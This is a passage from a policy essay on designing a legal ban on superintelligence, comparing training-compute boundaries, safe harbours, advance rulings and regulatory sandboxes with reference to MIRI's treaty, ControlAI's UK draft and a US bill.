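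| Interpretability group whose AI agents run experiments | Probably legal | Probably banned: the agents may have all three | Unclear: its findings may help to build models | Legal | Legal |
| Security firm's vulnerability finder | Legal; approval above 10^22 | Legal if it does nothing else | Legal | Legal if defence is a permitted purpose | Legal if it does nothing else |
| Frontier company's next general model | Banned | Banned if highly autonomous | Legal if people take part | Legal if the stated purpose is peaceful | Legal until release |
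| Easiest route to superintelligence | Better algorithms or hidden chips | Adding autonomy later | Token human approval | A peaceful label | Use inside the company |

The purpose test and the ban on release would allow almost all the useful work, but they would also let the frontier company build its next model. MIRI's treaty would stop that model and make the other routes difficult, but it would also require universities to accept inspectors, wait for approvals and give up some research. A legislator could reasonably prefer the treaty if they think superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, but not if they think the danger is remote.

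Some boundaries are worse than others. A ban on self-improvement without human input would frighten the interpretability group, which might make AI safer, by leaving it unsure whether its work was legal. A frontier company, which is what the ban's supporters are worried about, could comply by keeping a few people involved, so the ban would barely slow it down.

Legislators could do better by combining two boundaries, for example by banning unlicensed training only for models that are both general-purpose and trained with more than 10^25 operations. Such a law would not cover any of the four useful projects, including a protein model much larger than ESM3. The hospital might have to wait for its supplier's next model, but it could keep the one it has. A frontier company might try to pass off a general model as a specialised one, but officials could inspect the training data before a very large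 run began, as the treaty proposes. Inspecting these runs would be much simpler than judging the purpose of every AI project in the country.

MIRI would object that the law does not restrict research on algorithms, so legislators would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. The protein laboratory would still be safe, because its model is not general. But legislators would eventually have to either restrict university groups that train general models or stop lowering the limit.

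## Could safe harbours and advance rulings protect lawful work?

Even a narrow ban would leave doubtful cases, such as an interpretability group whose AI agents run experiments overnight. Legislators can protect such groups without first settling exactly what the ban covers. A safe harbour protects anyone who meets stated conditions, and an advance ruling gives an applicant an official answer on whether a project is lawful before it begins.

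### How a safe harbour works

An exemption removes a category of work, such as medical research, from a ban, but people can still dispute whether a project belongs to that category. A safe harbour protects anyone who meets its conditions, even if it is unclear whether the ban would otherwise have applied.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act contains a well-known safe harbour for websites that host other people's uploads. If the owner of a site doesn't know about a pirated film, removes it promptly after a complaint and meets a few other conditions, the copyright holder can't claim damages from the owner. A court doesn't have to decide whether hosting the film was an infringement.

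A superintelligence ban could protect the interpretability group in the same way if the group used only existing models, kept its agents away from the code and data for training new ones, and saved logs for inspectors. The group could then stop worrying about what "greatly accelerate" means. But the conditions must be easier to check than the ban itself. If the safe harbour required "reasonable care", the group's lawyers would have to interpret that phrase instead.

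An antitrust amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in 2026 would protect companies that share information for AI security, but a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and "exclusively" for a permitted purpose. A company that also hoped to win customers by sharing the information might lose its protection.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes safe harbours from civil liability. Developers would have to pay for any harm caused by a highly autonomous, general and capable system, however careful they had been. Liability would be lighter for narrow, weak or passive systems. The proposal would do little for a developer who fears prison, because it only affects who pays after an accident.

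Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate about the 2025 statement, has suggested a compromise in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. AI companies or a standards body would establish best practices for security and reducing risk, and a company that followed them would have a safe harbour from liability. One reader replied that the car industry already has detailed safety standards for software, including AI-driven systems. Engineers can update such standards more easily than legislators can amend a statute. But if companies write the conditions for their own protection, they have a reason to make them easy to meet.

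### Promises not to sue or prosecute

AI companies can also offer safe harbours. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked them to protect independent researchers who test AI models for flaws. Many companies' terms of service forbade the tests these researchers needed to run. The image company Midjourney, for example, had repeatedly closed the accounts of Reid Southen, a film artist who showed that its model could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

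Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed rules for disclosing flaws, and not to close those researchers' accounts. To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, a university or another independent body could vet researchers, or companies could let researchers appeal against a closure.

More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the idea, but it did not become standard practice. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a related legal exemption for AI research, partly because the researchers' main obstacle was companies' terms of service rather than copyright law. In 2025 Longpre and many of his co-authors were still asking companies for safe harbours.

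The Justice Department went further for computer security research in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith work. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. It does not protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it.

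That policy is reassuring, but it doesn't change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company can still sue a researcher under the Act, a state prosecutor can bring charges under the state's own hacking law, and a future attorney general can withdraw the policy.

This kind of protection is fragile, as marijuana growers in the United States found. In 2013 the Justice Department told prosecutors to give low priority to most marijuana cases in states that had legalised the drug. But in 2017 a federal appeals court allowed a Colorado couple to sue a neighbouring grower under racketeering law, because marijuana was still illegal under federal law. In January 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the 2013 policy.

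A promise from prosecutors would be even less useful in Britain. In 2001 Dianne Pretty, who was terminally ill, asked the Director of Public Prosecutions to promise not to prosecute her husband if he helped her to die. The House of Lords held that the director had no power to make that promise. English law also lets private citizens prosecute unless a statute restricts this, and ControlAI's draft does not. Public prosecutors could take over a private case and stop it, but a researcher would have to rely on them to do so. Dependable protection would therefore have to be in the Act itself.

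### Asking before starting

Governments already answer questions about whether a plan is legal. The table compares four American procedures, with approximate figures.

| Procedure | Volume | Waiting time | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private letter ruling on tax | About 1,000 a year | Often six months or more | Binds the tax authority for that taxpayer, if the facts were accurate |
| No-action letter from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | More than 250 requests about shareholder proposals in the 2024 season | Weeks to many months | States the staff's view, without binding the commissioners, courts or private litigants |
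| Export classification | Thousands a year | 14 days under the regulations, often longer in practice | Settles an item's category under the Commerce Department's rules, but is not a licence |
| Justice Department opinion on foreign bribery | About 60 since 1980 | 30 days after a complete request | Creates a presumption that the conduct is legal, which prosecutors can try to rebut |

The bribery opinions are the closest match to what a superintelligence ban would need, because bribing a foreign official can lead to prison, so their low number is discouraging. Givati's *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (2009) examines why taxpayers are similarly reluctant to ask for rulings. A request draws the authorities' attention to a transaction they might never have noticed, and puts the question to their best specialists. Many taxpayers therefore do better by not asking. A developer with a borderline AI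 project would have the same reason not to ask, and much more to lose from an unfavourable answer.

Agency staff can also stop giving answers when they are busy. In November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that they would stop giving substantive answers to most requests about shareholder proposals for that proxy season, citing limited time and resources after a government shutdown.

Even a favourable ruling can make people doubt whether similar work is lawful without one. In 2019 the SEC's staff sent a company a letter clearing it to sell digital tokens that customers could spend on private jet flights. Hester Peirce, one of the commissioners, complained that the tokens were so clearly not securities that the letter might make people think the law reached further than it did. Likewise, if officials issued a ruling to one protein laboratory, cautious funders might require every other protein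 laboratory to get one. Officials could reduce that risk by publishing a ruling that applied to all laboratories doing the same kind of work.

### Evidence from regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually with limits on its customers and some relief from the normal rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first well-known sandbox for financial technology in 2016. It received 146 applications in the first year and accepted 50.

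Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering a sandbox. Their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50% in relative terms, such as from 10% to 15%. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

The FCA chose companies that it considered innovative and ready to test, so investors might have funded them anyway. The FCA admitted companies in batches, so the economists could compare companies already in the sandbox with companies that it would accept later. Both groups were good enough to get in, so a difference in quality is less likely to explain the result.

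The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legal clarity, so the 15% isn't an estimate of it. A company may apply just when it is preparing to look for investors, in which case its funding would have risen without the sandbox. Investors may also treat acceptance as a sign of quality, regardless of its effect on legal risk. Cornelli and colleagues found evidence that the sandbox both reassured investors about the companies and lowered regulatory costs.

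A failed financial product is also easier to contain. If a payment app with 500 test customers goes wrong, the company can compensate them. A sandbox for AI that improves itself would need secure computers and a limit on what the system could reach. Even then, supporters of a ban might reasonably think that no test was safe enough. A sandbox makes more sense for the security firm's vulnerability finder, which could attack copies of clients' systems on an isolated network.

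The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith doesn't face administrative fines for breaking the Act during the test, though it must still pay for harm to other people. In Britain, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, an earlier private member's bill from Lord Holmes, also included a clause on sandboxes but never became law.

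### What the two bills provide

According to Tom's Guide, the US bill's approval process is for developers of qualifying advanced models. A protein laboratory instead needs confirmation that its small model has no precursor trait and that the laboratory doesn't have to apply for anything.

The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar mentions no procedure for getting an advance ruling. It does propose an advisory board of AI experts and "model review processes", which the new department could extend to cover such rulings. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer who found one might be able to repair the model. But the summary includes no protection from prosecution for a developer who reports one.

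ControlAI's draft of the UK bill has no advance rulings either. Under section 13, the Home Secretary would tell developers what precautions to take to avoid improving a precursor skill. This could be a basis for a safe harbour, but a developer who takes every precaution gets only the presumption of innocence that every defendant has. Under section 8(3), failure to take a relevant precaution is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

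Section 13(3) would let the Home Secretary specify tests and thresholds as evidence that a precursor skill had materially improved, but the results would not be conclusive. A prosecutor could still argue that a laboratory's model had materially improved even if its results fell short of the official threshold.

The defence in section 22 for individuals who could not reasonably have known about the risk could even discourage people from asking for advice. If a scientist wrote to the Home Office with her doubts, received no answer and continued her work, her letter would be evidence that she knew about the risk.

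The closest thing to a safe harbour is section 23, which requires the government to create a self-reporting scheme within six months of royal assent, so that fear of prosecution doesn't deter people from reporting accidental results. Anyone reporting would have to show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. The scheme could help the company whose programming model unexpectedly learned to break into computers. But it would not help anyone decide whether to start a project, and the offences could take effect three months before the scheme had to exist.

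Legislators could improve the draft with a short amendment providing that anyone who takes the section 13 precautions, passes the official tests and stops at the first warning sign has not acted recklessly. The interpretability group would need further protection, because section 14 punishes intentional work on automated AI research without requiring proof of recklessness.

### A possible procedure for AI projects

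An advance-ruling office could close that gap. Suppose the interpretability group applied to one in Britain. The group would name the models it planned to use and describe how much compute the experiments needed, what tools its agents had, which decisions people made, and who would receive the results. It would not hand over the models. If it left out something important, the ruling would be void, as a British tax clearance would be.

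Technical specialists and lawyers would make the rulings together, in an office separate from the investigators. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, already has some of the necessary skills. The Act would have to state that work within the terms of a ruling is not an offence, so that the ruling would bind prosecutors, courts and anyone bringing a private prosecution.

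Thirty days would be a reasonable deadline for rulings on projects that used existing models or trained small ones, and 90 days for more complicated cases. Officials could pause the deadline only once, to request missing information. Without that limit, they could keep delaying a ruling by asking more questions, without technically missing a deadline.

The law must also settle what happens if officials don't answer a request for a ruling. American drug companies can begin a human trial 30 days after submitting their plans unless the FDA stops them. British tax law instead lets a company take its application to a tribunal if it gets no decision within 30 days on certain reorganisations. An AI ban could use both approaches, letting small projects start when the deadline passed and sending larger ones to a tribunal. Officials could still stop a small project later, but nobody could be punished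 for work done before that decision.

A ruling should last only about a year because, at the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a group could then do as much with the same compute as it could have done with about 2.8 times that amount a year earlier. The ruling should lapse sooner if the group switched to a more capable model or gave its agents new tools. If officials changed their minds for another reason, they could end the protection from a future date to give the group time to close the project safely.

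Applicants would worry about their secrets leaking as well as about going to prison. The US Internal Revenue Service publishes its rulings without taxpayers' names, and an AI office could do the same while also removing technical details that would help a competitor or an attacker. Reviewers could inspect the most sensitive designs at the developer's premises, so that foreign spies could not steal them all from one government database.

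The law should also forbid prosecutors from using an honest application for a ruling as evidence against the applicant. ControlAI's draft lets officials use information they obtain under their monitoring and enforcement powers to investigate and prosecute offences. If the same rule covered requests for rulings, a sensible lawyer would tell a client with a borderline project not to apply. Developers already under investigation should not gain this protection by applying.

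### Who would benefit?

Large companies usually get more from a system like this because they have lawyers to prepare applications and can choose which cases to bring first, which lets them influence how officials interpret the law. The standard fee for an American private letter ruling was $38,000 in 2024, although people on modest incomes paid about $3,000. An AI office could charge universities and small firms nothing and publish answers that others could rely on. The British sandbox is encouraging, since Cornelli and colleagues found larger effects for young and small companies.

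Officials may refuse whenever they have doubts, for the same reasons that university compliance officers do. The American tax authority publishes a list of questions on which it won't rule, and an AI office could put every difficult question on a similar list. A right of appeal would help some applicants, but a doctoral student's funding could run out before the hearing. Officials might find it easier to approve work with conditions. For example, they could allow the interpretability group's agents to choose experiments but not to change a model's training code.

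Lack of expertise is harder to fix, because AI companies can pay specialists far more than governments do. If the office received 2,000 applications a year and each took three working days, it would need 30 reviewers working 200 days a year. With only 20, it would answer about 1,330 applications and end the first year with a backlog of six months' work. In the United States, the new department would have to hire these people while also writing the rules that would end the pause. Legislators could delay the precursor offences until the office was ready, but supporters who fear that superintelligence is close would consider that delay dangerous.

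Supporters of a ban also have reason to fear that a ruling could protect dangerous work. A company could divide one large project into 20 harmless-looking applications, or get approval for a safety study and then use the results to train a stronger model. The office would need to ask about related projects and check a sample of approved ones. Even an honest applicant might discover that its model has a dangerous ability nobody had predicted. The ruling should then protect the applicant from punishment for work already done, but it should also require an immediate report and allow the minister to stop the work.

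The office would still make some mistakes, and a mistaken ruling on a frontier model could be far more serious than one on a hospital's letter-writing software. Legislators could therefore exclude general-purpose training runs above 10^25 operations from advance rulings. Frontier companies would still have to apply for a licence or obey the ban, and the office's staff would have more time for laboratories and small firms.
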